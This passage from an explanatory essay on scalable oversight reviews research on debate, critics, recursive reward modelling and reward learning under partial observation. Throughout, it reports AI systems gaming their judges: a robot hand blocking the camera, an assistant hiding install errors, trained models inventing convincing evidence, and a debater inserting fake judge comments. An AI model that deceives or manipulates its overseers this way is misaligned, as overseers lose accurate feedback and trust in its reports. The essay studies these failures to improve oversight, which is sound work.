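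The usual reply is redundancy. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time. With 20 disks, it takes just over a million moves. Each call to a model chose one move, and the system kept asking until one move was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right move wins with probability

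pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

For p = 0.99 and k = 2, this is about 99.99%. The chance of getting through 100 steps then rises from 37% to 99%, and each step takes just over two votes on average. A run of a million steps would still almost certainly fail with k = 2, but would have a 99% chance of success with k = 4. Meyerson and colleagues' system completed the whole puzzle without an error.

The researchers had divided the puzzle into steps themselves, and each step had a definite right answer. Few real tasks are like that. Voting also needs the right answer to be more likely than any particular wrong one, and it can't reveal a flaw that no helper can recognise, as in an obfuscated argument.

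A different kind of check compares answers with each other. One of Christiano and colleagues' puzzles asks for the shortest route between two points in a network. If a copy of X names a first stop that isn't connected to the starting point, the program returns a question mark instead of building on the mistake. This catches some errors that voting would miss, but only if the answers conflict.

Neither check helps when the small view is misleading. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but Wu and colleagues' model, working from that passage alone, summarised it as a marriage proposal. A hundred helpers given the same passage might well make the same mistake, and adding more votes would make the wrong answer look more certain.

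## Judging work through assistants and critics

Amplification splits up a question so that helpers can answer it together, while recursive reward modelling splits up the evaluation. In recursive reward modelling, one system produces a whole piece of work, and assistants help a person decide how good it is.

Leike and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs experiments and writes a research paper. Training it could go as follows:

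1. The person trains assistants on tasks narrow enough to evaluate unaided, such as comparing a graph with the data behind it. The person rates each assistant's work, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to get high scores from the reward model.
2. The research system writes a paper.
3. Each assistant reports on one aspect of the paper.
4. The person reads the reports and rates the paper.
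5. Another reward model learns from these ratings, and the research system trains on its scores.
6. The research system can now help the person evaluate something harder, such as a plan for a whole research programme.

Suppose there are four assistants.

| Assistant's task | What it reads | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Check the experiments | Code and logs | All 40 runs match the description |
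| Check the graphs | Graphs and data | One graph leaves out three failed runs |
| Check the novelty | Earlier papers | Nobody has published this result |
| Check the writing | The paper | Clear throughout |

The person never opens the logs, but gives the paper a low rating because of the missing runs. No assistant checked whether the statistical test suited the data, though, so the research system could misuse statistics in every paper without losing any reward. Leike and colleagues therefore require the assistants to cover every aspect of the work together. They suggest that one system could propose how to divide up the evaluation while another looks for aspects the first has left out.

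All of this assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, because checking whether "yes" is correct takes as much work as answering. Leike and colleagues think the assumption holds again if the system also has to explain its answer, since an explanation is usually easier to check than to write. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) describe a harder case, in which a person has to evaluate a plan for solving climate change. The person might need answers to complex economic questions, which might in turn depend on predictions about the effects of climate change. The assistants' tasks are then no easier than the original one.

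### Who checks the assistants?

At the lowest level, the person checks the assistants directly. Leike and colleagues compare the higher levels to a proof by induction. If the assistants at one level are trustworthy, the person can use them to train trustworthy systems at the next. The argument works only if small errors don't grow from one level to the next, and Leike and colleagues leave open whether they do.

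For example, suppose that 2% of the lowest assistants' reports are wrong, and that each higher level multiplies the error rate of the level below by r and adds 2% of its own. If r = 0.5, the error rate never exceeds 4%. If r = 1.5, it reaches about 26% at the fifth level. Leike and colleagues suggest keeping errors down by using several assistants at once or training some to look for the others' mistakes.

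*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes another way to check assistants. It hypothesises that criticising a critique is easier than criticising the original answer, so a person who can't evaluate an answer may still be able to evaluate a critique of it, or a critique of that critique. The researchers report that experiments in which people criticised each other's critiques supported this. They also tested people judging AI systems and AI systems judging each other.

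The hypothesis is more plausible for invented flaws than for missed ones. If a critic says that a graph omits three runs, a second critic can check this just by counting the runs. But if the first critic missed the omission, the second has to examine the whole paper again to find it.

### The critic's view

A critic's view is everything the critic sees about a task before writing its critique. It can be much larger than the judge's view. For example, an assistant might read all the logs while the person judging reads one line about them. The critique then becomes part of the judge's view.

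| The critic sees | It can find | It may miss or repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | Contradictions and implausible claims | Omissions and misquotations |
| The answer and its source | Omissions and misquotations | Errors in the source |
| The author's reasoning as well | The step where the author went wrong | The author's misunderstanding of the task |
| A reference solution | Departures from the reference | Errors in the reference |

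Saunders and colleagues give an example of a critique that requires the source. A story describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and near the end the narrator calls him "Minecraft Steve". A model summarised the setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should mention the video game setting, which a critic with only the summary could not have known about. A critic without the source may also complain about correct statements, as the tests of blind judges showed.

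An author's reasoning can help a reader recognise a correct answer, but it also makes a wrong one more convincing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measured both effects by having Claude Opus 4.5 judge answers to logic puzzles with and without the author's defence. With the defence, Claude rejected correct answers less often (2.5% of cases instead of 21.0%) but accepted incorrect ones more often (27.7% instead of 16.0%).

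Critics in the same study made a similar mistake. In 85–100% of the reviewed cases where a critic endorsed a wrong answer, it had accepted the author's framing of the problem and checked the answer against that. On a puzzle, for instance, it might apply the author's rule correctly without checking whether the rule was right.

A reference solution removes some of this dependence on the author, but it can contain mistakes. The researchers examined BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 programming tasks with automatic tests, and a language model flagged problems in 57% of the tasks. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including the first and the last. The range from 1 to 10 January contains ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge accepted them, but the test marked them wrong. A critic using that test as its reference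 would have rejected a correct program. Even a sound reference can lead a critic to reject other valid answers, as happened with the news summaries.

### Flaws a model can recognise but doesn't state

Saunders and colleagues trained language models on critiques written by people. Labellers looked for flaws in summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, either alone or with eight suggestions from the model. They found about 50% more flaws with the suggestions. When the model itself had written the summaries, labellers found at least one flaw in 78% of them with the suggestions and 54% without.

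Most of the additional flaws were minor, and the labellers might have accepted bad suggestions. To test this, the researchers asked people to write summaries and hide a flaw in each. Labellers found the flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The people who wrote the summaries considered 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so the labellers did not get noticeably worse at rejecting invalid complaints.

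The same model could also estimate the probability that a summary had a flaw, without naming one. To compare this ability with its critiques, the researchers had it write two answers and chose between them in two ways:

- By recognition: they kept the answer that the model thought less likely to be flawed.
- By critique: the model criticised both answers, a person assessed how valid and serious each criticism was, and they kept the answer with the less serious flaw.

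Selecting summaries by the model's ability to recognise good ones gave better results than selecting them by its critiques, and the gap stayed about the same as models grew larger. The model apparently had information about the quality of its summaries that it left out of its critiques, so a judge who relies on those critiques can't use it.

The gap does not prove that the model was concealing particular flaws. The researchers point out that it might have recognised a labeller's writing style and learned that this labeller's answers often had flaws, so it could predict a flaw without being able to say where it was. The gap also depended on the task, with recognition doing better on a type of logic problem and critique doing better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. On those questions, a person or program checked each criticism, which gave critique an advantage.

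### Bugs found and bugs invented

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT on programs written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the programs and describe each one. The contractors then compared critiques of the altered programs. The researchers trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to train the critic with reinforcement learning.

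Inserting bugs into code gives people a practical way to check the assistants. A person may be unable to judge an obscure complaint about unfamiliar code, but can easily judge whether a critique mentions a bug they inserted. People who had a description of the bug agreed more often about which critique was better. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automatic tests.

CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent about 50 minutes on each program. This is a strong result, because the contractors who inserted the bugs tried to choose ones that an AI critic sometimes missed. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But most of the programs were short, and nobody tested bugs spread over many lines.

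The critic also invented bugs and complained about trivial details far more often than people did. Making it list more problems increased its chance of finding a real bug, but produced more false complaints too. The researchers controlled this by generating 28 possible critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

A larger λ gives a longer critique. They did not know which λ would help people most.

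Contractors who edited CriticGPT's draft critiques wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own, because the contractors often deleted its comments. The edited reviews caught about as many real problems as CriticGPT did alone, so the contractors mainly helped by removing invented ones.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training examples that a person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without a critique, second raters gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit, since the 24% covers only examples that CriticGPT had flagged.

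Later work on mathematical proofs tries to train critics not to invent flaws. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) notes that a critic can earn full reward by giving a faulty proof the right score while describing mistakes that aren't there. The researchers therefore trained a second critic to check whether the alleged mistakes exist and justify the score. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a model to compare the flaws a critic reports with experts' notes, both to test critics and to reward them in training. This checks the critic's reasons as well as its verdict, but experts have to write the notes first.

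Another approach is to run an unreliable critic several times. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system that accepts an olympiad solution only if it passes five checks in a row. If each check independently misses a serious error 20% of the time, all five miss it only 0.03% of the time. But if each check also rejects a correct solution 10% of the time, only 59% of correct solutions pass all five. The researchers did not measure either rate, and repeated checks by the same model are unlikely to be independent.

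### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) tests critics with a judge that lacks skill but sees the whole task. A strong model proposes an answer, and a copy of that model, acting as the critic, agrees or disagrees. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its own answer with no critic.

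The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid of coloured cells. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
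|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two gains were not statistically significant, though the experiment could have missed a true gain of 3 to 5 points. The "judge checked" columns show how often, among correct verdicts, the judge did its own work, such as tracing the code, instead of repeating what the others had said. A language model made these classifications and nobody checked them by hand, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact percentages.

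In the three successful pairings, the critic mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers. The share of all cases in which the judge accepted a wrong answer fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes one such case. The task was to write a program that builds a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The program rejected values of s below n, but the true minimum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the program through the examples supplied with the problem and accepted it. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

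In one case that the gpt-oss judge got wrong, a program printed 4 for the input 0 when the correct output was 1. The critic identified the input that caused the failure, but the judge didn't check it against the code. It accepted the program with 99% confidence, on the false grounds that the program treated 0 as a special case.

From these results, the researchers identify two conditions for a critic to help:

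- The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones.
- The judge must check the critic's claims instead of treating them as testimony.

The critic's advantage over the judge in assessing answers predicts the results better than the gap between the critic's own ability to assess answers and its ability to produce them. In all five pairings, the strong model used as the critic was better at assessing answers than at producing them, but in the two where it did not help, it was no better than the judge at assessing them. This is a problem for the idea that critics will help simply because evaluating is easier than producing. Evaluating is easier for the judge too, so the judge may not need the critic's help.

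Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the study can't show that each is necessary. The first could explain both null results by itself, because a judge gains nothing by copying a critic no better than itself. A separate comparison gives the first condition some support. When the researchers gave the same Qwen3.5-122B transcripts to a judge of that size, the critic's benefit fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points because this judge did better unaided than the original judge.

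How much the critic helps also depends on the judge's prompt. A simpler prompt for the original Qwen judge halved the gain to 7.3 points, again by improving the judge's performance when it had no critic. The original prompt told the judge to be suspicious and look for counterexamples, which sometimes led it to invent them. In one case, the proposer and the critic both endorsed a correct program, but the judge rejected it because of a bug that the preceding line of code prevented.

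The critic's first message provided almost all the benefit. In the successful pairings, adding rebuttals made no measurable difference to macro-F1, and the verdicts with and without rebuttals agreed 94–99% of the time. On the programming problems, a second consultant defending its own separate answer did not help as much as the critic. One independent check may therefore be enough for labelling answers, though rebuttals could still matter when the models train against a judge.

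These critics missed mistakes more often than they invented them. Across the five pairings, they endorsed wrong answers in 7–20% of all cases. They objected to correct answers in under 2% of cases on puzzles and 3–11% on code, where a wrong trace of a program can convince a reader who doesn't run the program. CriticGPT had the opposite problem, probably in part because it was asked to list faults, mostly in programs known to contain one, whereas the 2026 critics could agree with the answer they were given.

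### Trusting an assistant too much or too little

People can also fail to check what an assistant tells them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who receive a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would remove the benefit of having a person involved.

Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, explains how to detect whether raters trust an AI assistant too much or too little. They trust it too much if they do worse with its help than without it on cases where it is wrong, and too little if they still make mistakes on cases where it is right.

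In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) applied these tests to fact-checking. Raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and an AI assistant searched the web, selected quotes, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Over 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, the raters' majority vote was right more often than the assistant, at 71.3% compared with 60.5%. The researchers then tested which parts of the assistant's output helped raters with these sentences.

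| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71% correct | 62% correct |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79% correct | 64% correct |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% correct | Worse than without help |
| Two reports arguing for opposite verdicts | No detectable change | No detectable change |

Showing raters the full report made them follow the assistant, whether it was right or wrong. Showing them only the quotes helped when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because the quotes could still be useful even then. Showing opposing reports, a simple form of debate, prevented excessive trust but gave no benefit, and raters may have ignored the reports.

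The researchers also combined AI and human ratings, using the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and a majority vote of people otherwise. This raised accuracy on all the sentences to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the people also saw the quotes. Some of the second increase may come from practice, because the unassisted ratings came from an earlier round and the raters were improving.

In the final round, individual raters without help reached 82.7% on the full set. The quotes no longer made a measurable difference on the difficult sentences, and seeing the full report with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than those working alone. Assistance that helps new raters can therefore become harmful as they gain experience, so its designers would need to keep testing it.

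## What a system learns when its reward depends on a partial view

A judge's mistakes can do more damage in training than in a single verdict, because the system becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Over thousands of outputs, it can learn to take advantage of anything the judge can't see. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case. A person watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and picked the clip in which it came closer to grasping an object. A reward model learned from these choices, and the robot trained on its scores. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it.

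A system can learn to do this without intending to deceive. From that camera angle, a hand in front of the object looked much like a hand around it, and both earned reward. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

### Rewarding what people believe happened

In the model by Lang and colleagues, a rater who sees only part of what happened rates what they believe happened, but standard training treats the rating as a judgement of what actually happened. With enough ratings, the system learns to maximise its apparent reward, which is the reward the rater would expect given what they saw.

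Their example of the software assistant shows the effect. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that the assistant can either install a program or skip it, and that installation works 80% of the time. A working program is worth 6 to the user, and skipping it is worth 0. A failure with an error message is worth −4, and a failure without one is worth −10 because the user finds out too late.

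The user sees only a log. If the log doesn't mention the program, the user thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried. The user therefore values such a log at 0.1 × (−10) = −1.

| Action | True reward | Apparent reward |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | −1 |
| Install and show errors | 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 4 = 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 | 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 1 = 4.6 |

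Showing errors is best for the user, but training rewards hiding them because an empty log looks better than an error message. This incentive disappears only if the user suspects a hidden failure at least 40% of the time. Lang and colleagues trained a simulated assistant on their own version of this example, and its behaviour switched at exactly the level of suspicion they had calculated.

This failure is called deceptive inflation. A system shows it if, compared with the best possible behaviour, it increases both the rater's average overestimate of its reward and its apparent reward. Here the average overestimate rises from 0 to 1.8.

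A suspicious user creates a different problem. Suppose a second program's installer prints nothing when it succeeds. The assistant can request a detailed log, but the user dislikes reading it, which lowers the value of a success from 6 to 4. Errors appear in both kinds of log. The user thinks an empty log has a 25% chance of meaning success and a 75% chance of meaning that the assistant skipped the job, so an empty log looks worth 1.5 to them.

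| Action | True reward | Apparent reward |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | 1.5 |
| Install with the ordinary log | 4.0 | 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.4 |
| Install with the detailed log | 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 | 2.4 |

Training now favours the detailed log. The user knows exactly what happened but is 1.6 points worse off than with the ordinary log. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, where the system makes the rater underestimate it less but lowers the true reward. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

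More trust would not fix this, because skipping the installation looks best if the user thinks an empty log means success more than 40% of the time. Installing with the ordinary log never looks best, since skipping also leaves the log empty and doesn't risk an error message.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever training on apparent reward leads to the wrong behaviour, provided each situation always produces the same observation. The reason is simple:

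apparent reward = true reward + overestimate − underestimate

If a system has a higher apparent reward than the best behaviour but a lower true reward, then the judge overestimates the system's reward more, or underestimates it less, than that of the best behaviour.

The result also assumes that the rater's beliefs don't adapt perfectly to the system. A user who knew that the assistant always hides errors would value an empty log at −10. If raters knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true reward would be equal on average. In practice, raters would have to keep revising their beliefs as training changes the system.

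### Correcting for the rater's beliefs

If the designer knew what the rater believed, they might be able to work backwards from the ratings to the true reward. The rater values each observation by averaging over the situations they consider possible, so the designer has to recover the value of each situation from these averages.

Sometimes the averages don't contain enough information. In the first example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. Suppose the user thinks there is a 10% chance that it had. If success is worth a with messages on and h with messages off, the ratings reveal only that

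0.9a + 0.1h = 6

The true values, a = h = 6, fit this equation, but so do a = 0 and h = 60, and more ratings of the same logs would not rule out the second pair. A system that learned the second pair would hide errors even though the designer had modelled the user's beliefs correctly.

In the second example, the ratings do determine the true reward. They leave one combination of values open, but that combination can't occur if the total reward is the sum of the rewards for individual states, as the model assumes. In general, the designer can recover the true reward, up to a constant, if every other reward would have led the rater to value at least one observation differently.

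Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small simulations based on these examples. Standard training never produced the best behaviour, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs produced it in three of the four. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings left the reward ambiguous. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred reward.

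Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of features, such as "the robot grasped the ball", because real people don't assign probabilities to every possible state of a computer. If a rater approves a clip and the designer knows that the rater believed the robot had grasped the ball, the approval should count in favour of grasping the ball, not holding a hand in front of the camera.

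This works only if the rater's beliefs vary enough. Suppose a rater cares whether a program works and whether it is tidy. If every program they see seems both to work and to be tidy, their ratings show only the combined value of the two. Rating a program that seems to work but to be untidy would help show how much they value each one. The method also needs another way to tell whether the robot really grasped the ball, since the rater can't.

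Lang and Forré show that the designer can use a broader model instead of the rater's exact list of features if that model can express every reward and every pattern of ratings that the rater's true beliefs allow, and if the beliefs in the model vary enough to leave no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but have not tested this.

Raters also have beliefs about what a system will be able to do after training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who assumes perfect driving prefers the clip of the cliff road, but if the trained car can't quite reproduce that drive, it may go over the edge. In an experiment with people, changing raters' beliefs about the agent's abilities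 also changed their preferences. Telling raters how capable a system is may therefore improve their feedback, even when the clips show everything that happened.

### Ratings after the outcome is known

Another approach is to wait until the rater can see the result. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied shopping chatbots that could see every product feature, while customers had to ask about them. A customer who needs an 8K television may be delighted when the chatbot says that one has 8K resolution, and find out only later that it doesn't.

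One chatbot learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and another from ratings given after a simulated outcome. A language model played the customers in training. Then 200 people used the chatbots. They gave one rating after deciding whether to buy, and a second after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
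|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The true benefit is −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest available price divided by the price paid. The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that helped people.

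A simulated outcome can work because the simulator doesn't use the chatbot's description of the product as evidence, so exaggerating the product's qualities doesn't improve the outcome the rater sees. But if the simulator consistently overrates some products, the chatbot could still learn to recommend those. The shopping task also suited the method, since the outcome revealed the very fact the customer had lacked. Waiting would help much less with advice whose consequences take ten years to appear, or with a security flaw that nobody notices.

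*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar effect when a model is trained on immediate ratings. The share of responses with the highest rating rose to more than 80%. On a shopping test, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this problem, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer QuALITY questions and to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY stories and the other on the general preferences of Chatbot Arena users. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with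 a few simple tests of their own.

Other people then judged the models' outputs. They had three minutes for each answer, with the story available, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs.

| Training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of QuALITY arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
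| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct. The trained question-answering models invented evidence that was more believable and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that were harder to read but passed all the tests the judges wrote. Judges spent slightly longer on its programs than on the untrained model's, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes.

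Later work has weakened the conclusion that ordinary training causes this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models for the questions never received the story, and the model in training saw only its beginning. GPT-4o estimated that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. In their rerun, the trained model chose either A or B about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

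Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. With the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original setup had not improved it. When they withheld the story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, it did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing story can't account for the whole original result.

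They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with people. The programming experiment had milder faults. About 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team explained that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long text. This is a reasonable way to study an extreme partial view, but the original paper did not mention this choice and presented the setup as standard practice. The experiment still shows that people accepted more wrong answers after this training, but we can infer little from it about how often the same thing happens when the reward model and the system can both see the evidence.

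### Adding a critic during training

In the August 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, Alice solved mathematics problems for a weaker judge that could see the whole problem. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the effects of training.

The judge's reliability was measured with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if its verdicts always match the truth and 0 if they are unrelated to it. When Alice trained against the judge alone, the coefficient fell steadily. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then declined. She learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or from Bob, the critic, who wasn't taking part. About 90% of her solutions contained these comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became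 more superficial.

When Bob argued against each solution, the judge's reliability stayed stable for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two points Bob added to the peak, because on a task without known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training, 2.6 points below the peak for training on verified answers. Kenton and colleagues compared versions of Alice and Bob from different stages of training to see whether they were still improving. Bob seemed to stop improving after about 25% of training and Alice after about 40%, and the researchers don't know why.

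One reason may be that the judge is hard to convince of the truth. In a separate experiment, Bob learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when rewarded using the true labels, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict.

Bob's instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but he was rewarded when the judge rejected them, and by late in training he rarely conceded. He often complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Against a judge that could not reason before answering, he invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem.

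Kenton and colleagues think debate training will teach the players to hack the judge unless something restricts them. In their study, the restriction was a word limit on critiques. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues note that the model in that experiment could already solve most of its easier problems before training, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning. If such differences explain the different results, the benefit of debate depends on details that a developer would have to get right without knowing the correct answers.

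Two other ways of presenting solutions did worse than the judge alone. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, Alice learned to exploit it faster. When she had to write her solutions in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

### Hidden, overlooked or argued away

The robot hand and Alice's fake comments both earned undeserved reward, but they needed different remedies, since white lines would not have helped the mathematics judge and a word limit would not have revealed the ball. A developer sees only that the judge approved bad work. There are at least three possible reasons for this, each with its own test and remedy.

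| What went wrong | How to test for it | What may fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The decisive fact was hidden | Show the judge the missing material | A better camera angle, a log the system can't edit, or a rating after the outcome |
| The judge could see the fact but overlooked it | Point to the fact without arguing about it | More time, smaller tasks, or a critic that points to specific places |
| The judge saw the fact but was persuaded to disregard it | Remove the argument and keep the evidence | An opponent, limits on what the system may write, or a judge trained to resist such arguments |

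If the judge is still wrong after all three tests, it probably lacks the skill to understand the fact. It then needs a better explanation, or a more capable judge has to replace it.

The study by Wen and colleagues contains more than one of these faults. The reward model could not see the story during training. The people who later judged the answers could open it, but they had only three minutes to search 5,000 words. They had the same story and the same time limit for answers written before and after the model was trained, and the comparison covered questions that both versions of the model had answered wrongly. The increase of about 24 percentage points therefore came from what the trained model wrote. For the programs, harder-to-read code may have made mistakes easier to overlook.

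Modelling the rater's beliefs can in principle help with any of the three faults, because the correction depends on what the rater believed, not why. But the designer has to know what the rater was mistaken about, which is easier to find out when the mistake comes from a fixed camera angle than when it comes from an argument the system has just learned to make.

Fixing one fault can cause another. A complete log reveals hidden errors, but the user may overlook them if the log runs to thousands of lines. A critic can point to the right line, but then the judge is exposed to the critic's persuasion too. A word limit reduces that danger but can cut short a useful explanation.

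Developers need to repeat the tests during training because the system keeps changing. Early in the mathematics experiment, the judge worked through solutions at length. Later, Alice used her comments to tell it what to conclude, and it checked less and less of the work. Pointing out her mistakes might have been enough at the beginning, but by the end the developer would also have needed to remove her comments.

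## Hiding information from the supervisor on purpose

An AI system can exploit anything its supervisor reads or measures, so designers sometimes withhold information from the supervisor. They accept that the supervisor will misjudge some more honest work in order to make misleading work harder to pass off.

| Hidden | From whom | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except very short messages | The person supervising | Fewer messages can manipulate the person | Judgement that depends on seeing the whole task |
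| What happened after a step | Whoever rewards that step | The system can't profit by rigging later results | Good strategies that nobody can foresee |
| Order, author or tone | The judge | Irrelevant preferences stop counting | Some of these cues are informative |
| Part of the evidence | Each member of a panel | Members make different mistakes | Connections between documents |
| Confidential or unrelated facts | The judge | Privacy, and less room to steer the judge | More checking, which is sometimes impossible |

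### The low-bandwidth overseer

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano worries about "attacks", messages that could make a cooperative person or model stop cooperating. An attack might be a clever argument for sabotaging the project. In amplification, one corrupted copy of the model could pass the argument on to others. Having ten copies vote wouldn't help, because the same argument may convince all of them.

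His remedy is to keep splitting questions until every piece is too simple to contain an attack. He measures the complexity of a query Q as

k(Q) = −log₂ µ(Q)

where µ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person choosing queries at random would choose Q. One way to choose at random is to take a part of some other query. "When did this happen?" is therefore simpler than "Did this cause the Great Depression?", because many other questions also lead to it. The scheme can work only if the pieces that nobody can split further are all simpler than the simplest attack.

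Christiano hoped to test this by brute force. Ten people who each write a query every 30 seconds could try about two million a year, and he thought that a little deliberate searching would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random queries would. He concluded that people could feasibly check the equivalent of 100 million (10⁸) random queries. He felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ queries containing no attack and unsafe with 10³⁰, but these figures are intuitions rather than measurements, and he didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear.

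*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) calls a person restricted to such a small set of inputs a low-bandwidth overseer. A set of 10⁸ to 10³⁰ inputs corresponds to roughly 10 to 38 words of ordinary English, or 6 to 24 greyscale pixels. The person can pass longer material to helpers without looking at it. A high-bandwidth overseer reads as much as they can in the time allowed, which might be 15 minutes or a day.

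Since the set of inputs is finite, one could in principle replace the person with a table of their answers. Saunders points out that a low-bandwidth overseer can therefore accomplish only what many such tables could together.

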